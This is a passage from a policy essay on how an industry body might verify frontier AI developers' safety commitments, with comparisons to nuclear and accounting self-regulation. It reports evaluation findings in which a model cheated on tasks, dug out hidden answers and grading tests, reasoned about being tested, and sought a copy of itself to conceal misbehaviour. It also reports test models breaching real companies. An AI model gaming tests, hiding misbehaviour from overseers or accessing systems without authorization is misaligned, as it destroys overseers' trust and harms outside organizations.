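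METR's estimates have become less precise as models have improved. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top is eight times the bottom under METR's usual rule and nearly 900 times the bottom when METR discards the cheating. This is a problem for examiners because precision matters most when a model is close to a dangerous threshold.

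METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable expert judgement, but OpenAI had supplied the scores, and an examiner can infer from the trend only what to expect of a typical new model. The evidence was therefore weak grounds for ruling out a break from the trend.

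Some of the cheating also exposed faults in the tests. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it tried to uncover the hidden tests that would grade its work. An examiner who saw only the final scores would have counted these as successes. In Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor similarly complains that earlier methods of testing AI agents checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and missed errors in the steps it took.

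Tests can also miss a risk entirely. According to Kahn, OpenAI found through internal use of a model that models working on long tasks created risks its existing evaluations had not captured, because such a model can combine many innocent-looking actions into a harmful one. A developer could have run every test it promised and reported every result accurately, and still have missed these risks.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also change how the model behaves. A brokerage may improve its conduct before an inspection too, but its examiners can read the records of an ordinary day in the previous year. AI examiners can read logs of real use, but only after people have started using the model. Before release, most of the evidence comes from tests, and a capable model can often tell a test from real work.

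METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found some of this reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported the misbehaviour, which suggests that it would catch something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

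To an examiner, a clean record could mean that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour well. Any monitoring system has the same weakness, because it records only the misbehaviour it detects. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine which explanation is true without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### How two examiners could disagree

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has a High threshold for self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, which METR was still using in June 2026, a model reaches this threshold if its effect, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, is equivalent to giving every one of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant".

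Suppose two competent examiners, both with METR's results, have to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached High. The stricter examiner uses the 11.3-hour figure because it comes from METR's usual rule. She reasons that nobody would call an engineer highly performant if he failed at half the jobs that lasted a day and a half, so she concludes that the model has not reached the threshold.

Her colleague prefers the estimate of 71 hours, about nine working days, because he thinks cheating reveals more about a model's character than about its ability. He also points out that a model can easily try again. If it succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. He concludes that the model has reached the threshold, although his argument assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

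They could disagree about the rest of the sentence too. "Every OpenAI researcher" might mean each researcher or the average one, which matters if a model helps programmers a great deal but is of little use to researchers who work mainly on theory. The 2024 baseline is also hard to measure now, because few researchers still work the way they did then. She might want an experiment comparing researchers with and without the model, while he might accept a survey of staff. Neither would be wrong, but their answers would decide whether OpenAI had to apply costly precautions.

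Homewood and colleagues describe three ways for a reviewer to grade such a commitment. The one requiring the least effort is to grade the commitment as written, either pass or fail or on a scale such as compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. Outsiders can easily understand the result, but it would depend on which of the two examiners did the grading.

Another approach is to translate the commitment into controls. The reviewer could ask whether OpenAI had decided before testing which measurements would count, whether the testers had used a version without guardrails, and whether someone outside the model's own team had approved the conclusion. Both examiners could give the same yes-or-no answer to each question.

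The most elaborate method grades the maturity of a company's processes on five levels, from "reactive" to "optimized". The target is often the middle level, at which the company has fully defined a process and carries it out consistently. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, since compliance requires only one level.

Translating commitments into controls seems the most practical method for an industry body, but examiners would then be checking the controls, and OpenAI could pass every one and still reach the wrong conclusion about the model. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. Most of the public would probably take a certificate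 from SAFA to mean that a company had passed both reviews.

The controls also need to be demanding. Homewood and colleagues warn that when commitments are vague enough to cover almost any behaviour, a review can become a box-ticking exercise. They cite Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic could not breach this statement, whether or not it consulted anyone. They would prefer companies to specify the conditions that trigger a consultation. SAFA could set these conditions for all its members at once.

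Reviewers should also be able to report that they cannot tell whether a developer complied. Homewood and colleagues allow for this when a reviewer has too little information. If SAFA's examiners had to choose between pass and fail, they would probably pass most doubtful cases, because a failing verdict is much harder to defend against a developer with its own experts.

### Evaluations that reached real companies

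An industry body that ran its own tests would also be responsible for any harm they caused. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, but they had reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment or while interacting with it.

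Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack had prompted Anthropic to check its own evaluations. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News) reports that all three mistakenly assumed they were still inside a simulation. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

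Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, from April, until late July. Two of the three organizations had not noticed a break-in, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). The victims' own records therefore did little to reveal the breaches.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six that were affected, according to the law firm Lowenstein. That low rate, about one in 23,500, would be a poor guide to the risk at another organization, because a single wrong setting can expose every run in the same environment. Lowenstein also cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

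Even so, a body like SAFA would face an unusual concentration of this risk. It would test several developers' most capable models, sometimes with their safeguards removed, for the skills that make an escape dangerous. It would need experienced security staff, insurance and permission to shut down a test immediately.

It would also need an agreement about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although the environment belonged to its partner. Another developer might blame the partner. If SAFA had run the environment, it would be investigating its own mistake and the developer's, and few outsiders would trust its findings. Someone else would have to investigate, which is a good reason not to have one organization do all the testing.

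### Who would do the testing

The government already has a testing office, CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). That is less than 1% of FINRA's projected operating expenses for 2026. An investigation like the one at OpenAI in the summer costs about $400,000 for the use of models, so 25 of them would consume the office's whole annual budget and leave nothing for salaries.

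CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the administration fired one within days of hiring him, and Kahn reports that this was because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. An examiner's ties to a developer are a legitimate concern, but much of the relevant expertise is inside those companies, so an office that rules out their former employees will struggle to find qualified people.

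In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the findings, while others thought the connection could bring CAISI more money and influence. For now, outsiders can learn very little about developers from CAISI's tests, however good the tests are.

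Congress could make CAISI's position more secure by passing a bill that a House committee advanced in June, which would put the office into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI has also found outside help with making tests. In October the AI company Scale published the DualChem benchmark through a partnership with the office. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

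Money alone would not solve the shortage of experts. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations piece by two former government AI officials and a co-author, argues that people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way will be a new body's scarcest resource, and that they will have no settled science of frontier assessment to apply. Benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the top, and results are often reported without their uncertainty.

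Homewood and colleagues compared several kinds of firm that could carry out compliance reviews. The four largest accounting firms have experience with such reviews and with sensitive information, but little knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation organizations such as METR and Apollo Research have the technical knowledge, but in 2025 they had no experience of compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest that an accounting firm could lead the work and hire an evaluation organization as a subcontractor.

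This is sensible, and it would let accountants check the procedures while specialists looked at the models. But the same few specialists are already in demand at Anthropic and OpenAI. If SAFA required every member to hire a qualified evaluator at once, it would probably raise existing evaluators' pay before it produced many new ones.

SAFA's planners have left open whether it should run tests itself. The best argument for doing so is that a single team could apply the same scoring rules to every member, whereas two auditors who treated cheating differently could report 11 hours for one company's model and 270 hours for a rival's equally capable model.

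SAFA could get much of that consistency by writing the rules and leaving the tests to others. It could specify how auditors must score cheating, which version of the model they must use and how much effort they must put in before reporting that the model lacks a capability. Running the tests as well would be expensive and would make it harder for SAFA to notice faults in its own methods. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends separating three functions: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building shared test equipment, and carrying out evaluations. Under that proposal, AI companies could pay for the equipment but not for the definitions, whereas SAFA, as reported, would have them pay for the definitions.

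A workable compromise would have SAFA set the testing rules, qualified auditors run the tests, and CAISI repeat a sample of them. CAISI would need far fewer staff for this than for testing every model, but it would have to start publishing again for the public to benefit.

Whoever runs the tests will also have to keep the questions secret from developers. CAISI's parent institute announced a platform in July that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This helps only until the questions are used, because if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to see every question, and the test may be good for only one round. Replacing it would take more of the experts' time, especially in subjects such as biology, where few people can write good questions.

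Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes in a test. If only the examiners see the questions, outsiders can't point out that a question has an obvious shortcut or is marked against a wrong answer. The examiners could publish questions after using them, except for those that contained dangerous information. They would learn about their errors late, but they could still correct the results and write better tests for the next model.

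### Verifying conduct instead of capability

SAFA's supporters could accept all of this and still say that examiners would have plenty to do. Many known failures by AI developers had nothing to do with the science of capability tests. For example, an examiner could have used dated records to establish that xAI's revised framework and Google's model card were late.

The misconfigured evaluations support this reply. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News. The review found evidence that had been in the company's transcripts for up to three months. If an industry body had required members to search their transcripts every month, Anthropic would probably have found the first intrusion in the spring.

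The examiners would have to know what to search for. With six affected runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one or more of them. A targeted search for connections to the internet would be far more effective. Random samples are better for checking whether a set of records is complete, which is how the investigators at OpenAI used them with the agents' messages.

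Interviews can also reveal what records do not. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had not shared with senior management. They also cite studies finding that people tend to do better work when they expect an audit, so reviews might improve compliance even when they uncovered nothing. But employees may censor themselves in interviews because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or hope to profit from a successful release. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers. None of these measures would work well if the company chose which employees could speak freely, as OpenAI did with Apollo.

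Checking conduct would not catch a developer that followed every procedure and honestly reached the wrong conclusion about its model. But it would preserve a record of how the developer reached that conclusion, which other experts could challenge. For this to help the public, SAFA would have to report on each kind of commitment separately instead of issuing a single pass. A useful certificate for GPT-5.6 Sol could have confirmed that METR tested the final version. It would also have recorded that the model cheated at an unusually high rate and that METR's estimates of its time horizon differed by a factor of more than 20.

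## Mutual scrutiny among a handful of rivals

Once examiners have recognized a breach, someone has to decide whether to make it public. In a small industry body, the companies with influence over that decision would be the offender's direct competitors, and they would expect the same examiners at their own offices soon. SAFA would start with three founders and might grow to about ten members. FINRA has more than 3,000, so most brokers neither gain nor lose much when it disciplines another.

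### Why rivals might watch each other well

In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Lawfare, April 2026), the law graduate Mark Thomas expects an SRO for frontier AI to have perhaps a dozen members and thinks the small number would mostly help. Bernie Madoff was able to hide a huge investment fraud among thousands of broker-dealers, but the public and a government supervisor could watch a dozen AI developers much more closely.

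Developers would also have a motive to see the rules enforced. In his July article, Thomas argues that "members want their rivals scrutinized", because any rule burdens some developers more than others, so someone always benefits when the body enforces it. Rivals have the skills to check each other, too. They can test a competitor's model the day it comes out, and they employ many of that competitor's former staff. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models by agreement and published the results, some of them unflattering. But such tests, like those in Hassabis's plan, are better at checking products than at checking whether developers keep their promises.

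Members also share some of the damage when one of them fails. OpenAI, for example, had to change its Sol model after the government acted against Anthropic's Fable 5. A developer that expects a competitor's accident to lead to new restrictions has a good reason to prevent such accidents.

Despite his paper's title, Thomas wants full-time enforcement staff, not other developers, to examine members, who would help write the rules. He concedes that a small membership concentrates power in companies with great political influence. His remedies include a strong independent presence on the board, protection for whistleblowers and a supervising agency willing to intervene, which SAFA would lack.

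He is less confident about small groups when he discusses a rival scheme, in which developers would lose legal protection if another member's lapse led the government to decertify their shared body. He warns that such a body, if it had few members, would lack the peer pressure that deters members from breaking the rules. He would therefore set a minimum membership, though he does not say what it should be.

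### When silence pays

Suppose developer A learns that developer B released a model without running a test it had promised. If A exposes B, some of B's customers switch to A, a gain of 10 for A. B then retaliates by searching A's record for breaches, urging examiners to look at A's weakest projects, and opposing A's proposals inside the organization. As a result, A loses 3 in every later period. These numbers are illustrative.

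A cares less about losses that are further away. If it discounts each period by a factor of 0.8, a loss of 3 in the next period counts as 2.4 today, the one after that as 1.92, and so on. The total cost of retaliation is:

3 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 3 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 12

Since 12 is more than 10, A does better to keep quiet. With a discount factor of 0.7, the total is 7 (3 × 0.7 / 0.3), so A does better to expose B. The two choices are equally good when the factor is about 0.77.

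The discount factor partly reflects how long A expects to deal with B. A developer that thinks next year's models will decide the whole market has little reason to fear a ten-year grudge. But members of a standing body with regular meetings expect to deal with each other for years, so founding SAFA could make them less willing to expose each other.

B can make the same calculation about A. If both have something to hide, each can stay silent, expecting the other to do the same. They don't need an explicit pact, which would create antitrust risk. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, which pointed to rival models, is a mild example of how retaliation could work. Any developer thinking of exposing a rival would have to expect a similar reply.

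Shared reputation also makes exposure less attractive. If a public scandal led customers to distrust all AI developers and lowered A's payoff by 4, A's gain from exposing B would fall from 10 to 6, and A would do better to stay silent even at a discount factor of 0.7. A would still want B to fix the problem, but privately.

Among thousands of firms, retaliation almost disappears. Suppose members inspect each other, the body assigns inspectors at random, and B can hurt A only when it inspects A. In a body with five members, B inspects A in a quarter of periods, so an average loss of 3 per period means that A loses 12 from each hostile inspection. With FINRA's 3,184 members, B would inspect A about once in 3,183 periods. At a discount factor of 0.8, A's total loss from retaliation would fall from 12 to about 0.015. The gain from exposing B may also shrink, because B's customers have thousands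 of other firms to choose from, but a competitor in the same town could still win many of them.

Even within the range of three to ten members, the number of members affects how likely a breach is to be revealed. Suppose every other member knows about a breach and each independently has an 80% chance of staying silent. The chance that nobody reveals it is 64% (0.8²) with three members and about 13% (0.8⁹) with ten. Real companies would watch what the others did, so their choices would not be independent, but a breach would still be harder to keep secret in the larger group.

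Several changes to the body's design would alter A's calculation:

- **Examiners employed by the body.** They have no products of their own for B to attack, and A no longer has to decide whether to report what they find.
- **Anonymous reports.** In a body of five, B would have four suspects. If it punished one at random, A's expected cost at a discount factor of 0.8 would fall from 12 to 3, and reporting would pay. This fails if only one rival could have known about the breach.
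- **Reports from B's own staff.** An employee does not have to fear an inspection by B, but may fear for her job, and in an industry with few employers she may struggle to find another. FINRA set up a whistleblower office after the Madoff case.

None of these changes makes expulsion a believable threat. If SAFA's three founders paid equal shares, expelling one would cost SAFA a third of its income. SAFA would also lose access to one of the developers it was founded to check, while the expelled company could keep selling its models.

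### The nuclear operators' institute

The most encouraging precedent is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities founded after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and which they fund. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* counted 27 members. It described INPO as self-regulation through peer review and attributed the industry's support to the recognition that any one utility's actions affect all the others.

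INPO sends teams that include staff on loan from other operators to each plant, and grades the plant from one (best) to four. It does not publish the grades, but according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed session every year. Executives whose plants are near the bottom sit through this in front of the people whose opinion probably matters most to them.

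In *Hostages of Each Other*, a book on the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, Rees counts the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. James Ellis, who ran INPO, gives five reasons for it: the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, the industry's support, accountability, and independence from both the members and the regulator. Under accountability he includes blunt language, numerical grades, pressure from other companies, the effect on insurance rates, and confidentiality. A presentation by Wallace (2011) lists the same five factors and describes INPO's inspections as intrusive and comprehensive.

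Insurance may explain why the companies take INPO so seriously. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, points out that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, in effect made the plants each other's insurers. They would all have to pay for an accident at any one of them. He also says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership voluntary in name only.

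Much of this evidence comes from people with a reason to praise INPO. World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that INPO's leaders told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill how self-regulation had transformed safety. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said it might recommend a similar body for oil drilling, but only in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

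INPO would fail the disclosure step, because the public doesn't learn which plants did badly. This confidentiality may be part of why INPO works, since operators can be frank with inspectors who won't embarrass them in public. The NRC also makes its own checks on the public's behalf. If AI developers copied the confidentiality without a regulator like the NRC, the public would have to take the developers' word for the results.

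### When accounting firms reviewed each other

From 1977 until 2002, US accounting firms that audited public companies ran a system of mutual inspection. By the end, about 1,200 firms belonged to it, and each had another accountant review its quality controls every three years. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) reports that more than 90% of reviewed firms chose a team from another firm over one assembled by the profession's main association. A private oversight board funded by the members monitored the reviews.

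Five of the members were far larger than the rest. One of them, Arthur Andersen, audited the energy company Enron, and another, Deloitte & Touche, reviewed Andersen. Deloitte had found no problems in 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reports that Deloitte examined 240 Andersen audits in its next review and again found "reasonable assurance" that the firm's quality controls met professional standards. Andersen announced the result in early January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. In June a federal jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice (Lyke, 2003, *Auditing and Its Regulators*). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

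The Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) shows that Deloitte finished its favourable review of Andersen after Enron had announced that it would restate four years of accounts. The announcement came less than a week before Deloitte was due to present its findings to Andersen, so Deloitte extended its work to cover audits by Andersen's Houston office, which it had not previously selected, and Andersen's policies on the kinds of transaction involved in the restatement. CNN (2002) dated the review to 31 August 2001, months before the scandal, which would make Deloitte's mistake easier to forgive, but that date was the end of the year under review.

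Deloitte's review of Andersen did not cover the Enron audits. Under the system's rules, reviewers normally left out any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, so they skipped the cases where the evidence of failure was strongest. Deloitte criticized some of Andersen's documentation and its communications with clients' audit committees, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002), but its overall verdict was clean.

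This doesn't prove that Deloitte went easy on a rival. The oversight board's staff spent about 700 hours monitoring the review and agreed with the verdict. A clean report also gave no assurance about any individual audit. The gap in the rules may be enough to explain the failure, even if no one feared retaliation.

The other reviews of large firms are consistent with such a fear. KPMG gave Ernst & Young a clean report, and PricewaterhouseCoopers received one soon after an internal investigation had found more than 8,000 violations of the rules on auditors' independence from their clients. When Ernst & Young reviewed McGladrey & Pullen, a firm outside the top five, it issued a critical report. McGladrey was less able to retaliate, but it may also have had worse controls, since Ernst & Young attributed the problems to accounting practices McGladrey had recently taken over. The only member the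 system expelled in its last year was a practice named after a single accountant, which had not taken the corrective steps it had agreed to.

Research on the wider membership gives more support to the idea that competitors will expose each other. Two of the studies Löhlein reviews, which measured competition by the distance between firms' offices, found that reviewers gave more unfavourable opinions when they competed directly with the reviewed firm. This fits the incentives in a large membership, where a firm can win a neighbour's clients and has little reason to expect that neighbour to review it next. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, also found that firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after critical ones, so clients evidently learned something about quality from the reports.

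Letting firms choose their reviewers undid some of this. One study found that firms that chose their own reviewer got milder opinions than those that accepted a team from the professional association. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that firms were more likely to switch reviewers after a bad report. In another survey that Löhlein cites, almost half the firms said they had worked on audit documents before handing them to the reviewer.

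The Public Oversight Board concluded that the process had lost credibility because people saw it as "clubby" and not rigorous enough. The largest firms also resisted the board as a group. In July 2001 the board asked them for documents to check their independence from their clients, and it still did not have the documents in January 2002, when it voted to disband.

In its parting proposal, the board wanted to end mutual review among the few large, powerful firms and keep a version of it among the many smaller ones. Each year, a new institute's own employees would inspect every firm that audited more than 100 public companies, with no activities off limits. Smaller firms could go on reviewing each other, but the institute would choose and pay the reviewers.

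Congress instead created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors examine the largest firms every year and the others every three years. Many researchers think this made inspections more independent but less expert. Experienced partners at large firms complained that the inspectors understood the firms' methods less well than internal reviewers did, and some inspectors failed to look at the riskiest parts of an audit.

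The PCAOB's inspectors nevertheless reported many failures. *How an Agency You've Never Heard of Is Leaving the Economy at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO, counted 808 audits by the Big Four accounting firms that inspectors had judged so defective that the firms should not have vouched for the client's accounts or controls. POGO was criticizing the PCAOB for bringing only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their employees, but the count also shows that inspectors who don't work for a rival firm are willing to record a large firm's failures. How their detection rate compares with that of peer reviewers is less certain, because the two systems graded firms differently.

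### How AI developers compare

| | INPO | Accounting peer review | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 in the NRC's count | About 1,200, five of them dominant | Three founders |
| Who inspects | INPO teams with staff on loan from other plants | Usually a firm chosen by the one under review | Qualified auditors, and possibly SAFA itself |
| Who learns of a bad result | The industry's executives | The public | Open |
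| Do members compete for the same customers? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Do members pay for each other's accidents? | Yes | No | No |
| Government body alongside | The NRC, a regulator | The SEC, a regulator | CAISI, which is not a regulator |

SAFA's founders resemble the big accounting firms more than the nuclear operators. A utility gains few customers when a plant in another state closes, so it can help that plant without losing business. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to the same companies, so each has more to gain than a utility does from a rival's public embarrassment, and more to lose by lending that rival its best engineers.

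Frontier AI developers share a reputation to some extent. When Anthropic checked its own evaluations after the Hugging Face attack, it was learning from a competitor's accident, as INPO's members are supposed to do. But a developer can also respond to such an accident by advertising itself as the safe choice, so the damage to reputations is less evenly shared than it was among nuclear operators after Three Mile Island.

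A mutual insurance pool could bring the developers' interests closer together. If five developers agreed to split each other's liabilities equally, a $10 billion claim against one would cost each $2 billion, and each would want to know how the others tested their models. They would have to set up the pool by contract or persuade Congress to require it. But the pool would also give them a new reason to keep breaches out of the news, because publicity attracts claims that all would have to pay.

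Financial ties can also weaken a rival's incentive to expose a breach. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, and both would help run SAFA. Suppose, again for illustration, that Google owned 10% of Anthropic and that exposing a breach would cut Anthropic's value by 40. Google would lose 4 on its investment, so a competitive gain of 10 would shrink to 6. OpenAI would then be the only founder whose incentive to expose Anthropic was not reduced in this way.

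The ties extend beyond the founders. Microsoft develops its own models and holds a large stake in OpenAI, while Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rented computing power from Google. A customer that depends on a supplier for scarce chips may hesitate to accuse that supplier of breaking a safety promise, whatever its contract says. Thomas lists blocs of companies that own parts of each other among the dangers independent board members should guard against.

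Investors sometimes do look for problems in the companies they fund. It was Amazon's own researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguard, even though Amazon stood to lose if Anthropic's product failed. An investor or cloud supplier may also want to know about a danger before it becomes a liability. Such a company has reason to look for problems, but publishing them would still cost it money.

SAFA could take the decision to disclose a breach away from its members. The PCAOB publishes weaknesses in a firm's quality controls only if the firm has not fixed them within a year, which rewards prompt repairs and doesn't depend on a rival's willingness to speak. A year is too long for a model that may be obsolete in months. SAFA could give a member 30 days to fix an ordinary breach, publish the finding whether or not the member fixes it, and require immediate disclosure when a dangerous model is already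 in use.

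## Capture through funding, staffing and board seats

Taking decisions away from members helps only if the new decision-makers are independent of them. A regulator is captured when it serves the interests of the firms it regulates, either by being lax with them or by imposing rules that burden their competitors, and an industry body can do both at once.

Critics accuse FINRA of laxity even though the SEC oversees it and public governors hold most of its board seats. According to Kahn, Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly said that it favours the brokerages that fund it over individual investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting,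 which advises securities litigation firms, counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

Thirteen firms are about 0.4% of FINRA's members, and a slow start in using a new power doesn't prove capture. Bennett's complaint is more serious because he had inside knowledge of the cases and it concerns the members whose fees probably matter most to FINRA's budget.

### Five routes to capture

Members can gain influence over an industry body even if everyone who works there is honest. The table lists five ways this could happen and the verification step each one weakens most.

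| Route | How it works | Step it weakens most |
|---|---|---|
| Members pay the budget | The body hesitates to punish a company whose money it needs | Consequence |
| Members' former or seconded staff write the tests | The tests reflect the risks and methods those companies already take seriously | Detection |
| Examiners depend on members for information | Examiners avoid pressing a company whose help they will need again | Access |
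| Members elect the board | Governors who owe their seats to members decide which findings to publish | Disclosure |
| Standards settle at what members already do | Little of what members do counts as a breach, so examiners have little to find | Detection |

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack came close to the third route, because the investigators' worry about future invitations affected how they drafted their report. Thomas suggests a partial remedy. Each developer would name safety officers, who would form a committee that could contact the SRO's board directly. The SRO could also license those who sign off on evaluations. The developer would still pay a safety officer's salary, but a licence that other developers recognized would make it easier for her to report a problem and find another job.

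The last route is the hardest to notice, because a body whose members all comply looks successful. Suppose SAFA's three founders test new models for ten, six and three weeks, and SAFA must set a common minimum. If all three must agree, the minimum will probably be three weeks, and none of them will have to change anything. If two votes are enough, it could be six weeks, which would make the laxest founder test for longer but might also encourage the most careful one to cut back.

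SAFA would be especially exposed to this. According to ETV Bharat, its main role would be to set practical benchmarks for safety commitments the three companies have already made. Thomas expects that, without pressure, even an SRO created by statute would write one set of rules that satisfied the law "and then stop". He would therefore let the supervisor demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline.

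### Laxity and barriers to entry

People who worry about lax oversight and people who worry about barriers to entry often both call the problem capture, but they want different remedies. The first group wants stricter rules and more outsiders to enforce them. The second fears that the largest developers want strict rules because smaller competitors would find them harder to meet.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role in governing AI but argues that they cannot replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, published by the Roosevelt Institute in 2026). In *Fear Itself*, another article from the progressive institute, Wilkins (2026) calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner,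 whom Kahn quotes, says that "self-regulation is not viable".

Aidan Gomez of Cohere has raised the second worry, telling CNBC that a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everyone and that many other parties need a say, as Le360 reports. His company competes with SAFA's founders, so he has a commercial reason to object, but those whom a barrier would keep out are also the most likely to notice it. 李 reports a similar fear that SAFA could become a new barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers, who might have little part in writing its standards.

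David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump, seems to have moved towards this view. In July he said that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. By mid-September he was warning of an AI cartel and telling companies that wanted to slow down to do so individually. The proposal had changed between those statements, because leading developers had begun to call for a joint slowdown.

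Cost is the simplest barrier. If SAFA's tests and audits cost $20 million per model, that would equal 1% of what a developer spent on a $2 billion model, but 20% of what it spent on a $100 million model. Thomas considers the cost of participation trivial compared with what any frontier developer spends on computing, and he wants frontier start-ups to join so that the body represents their interests. He is probably right about those companies, but the danger is greater for developers below the threshold if customers or insurers begin to demand SAFA's certificate from everyone.

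Rules can also favour one business model over another. A requirement to monitor how people use a model after release would be easy to meet for OpenAI or Anthropic, which run their models on servers they control. An open-weight developer could not comply, because anyone can download the model and run it in private. The rule might still be justified for dangerous models, since being unable to monitor their use is a real risk. But if SAFA applied it to models that had shown no dangerous capability, it would protect closed developers from competition without making anyone much safer.

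Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, accepts that a FINRA-style body may be the best option. He argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that members should not decide who counts as a frontier developer, because a body with only a handful of members is easier to capture than FINRA. He also wants any compulsory scheme to expire after five years unless Congress votes to renew it, so that the body must show it has improved security without becoming a cartel. The vote would be a useful check, but by then the largest developers would have had five years to make the scheme suit them and would lobby hard to keep it.

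### The Gujarat audit trial

The best experimental evidence on conflicts of interest among auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as the companies that signed the White House Accord will. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed these arrangements for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

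The existing system had several formal safeguards. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below what a proper audit would have cost for most plants. Some auditors evidently skipped measurements and made up the results.

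To measure the extent of this, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the readings. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, auditors working under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants compared, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance, and many of these were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

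For the other half of the plants, the trial changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
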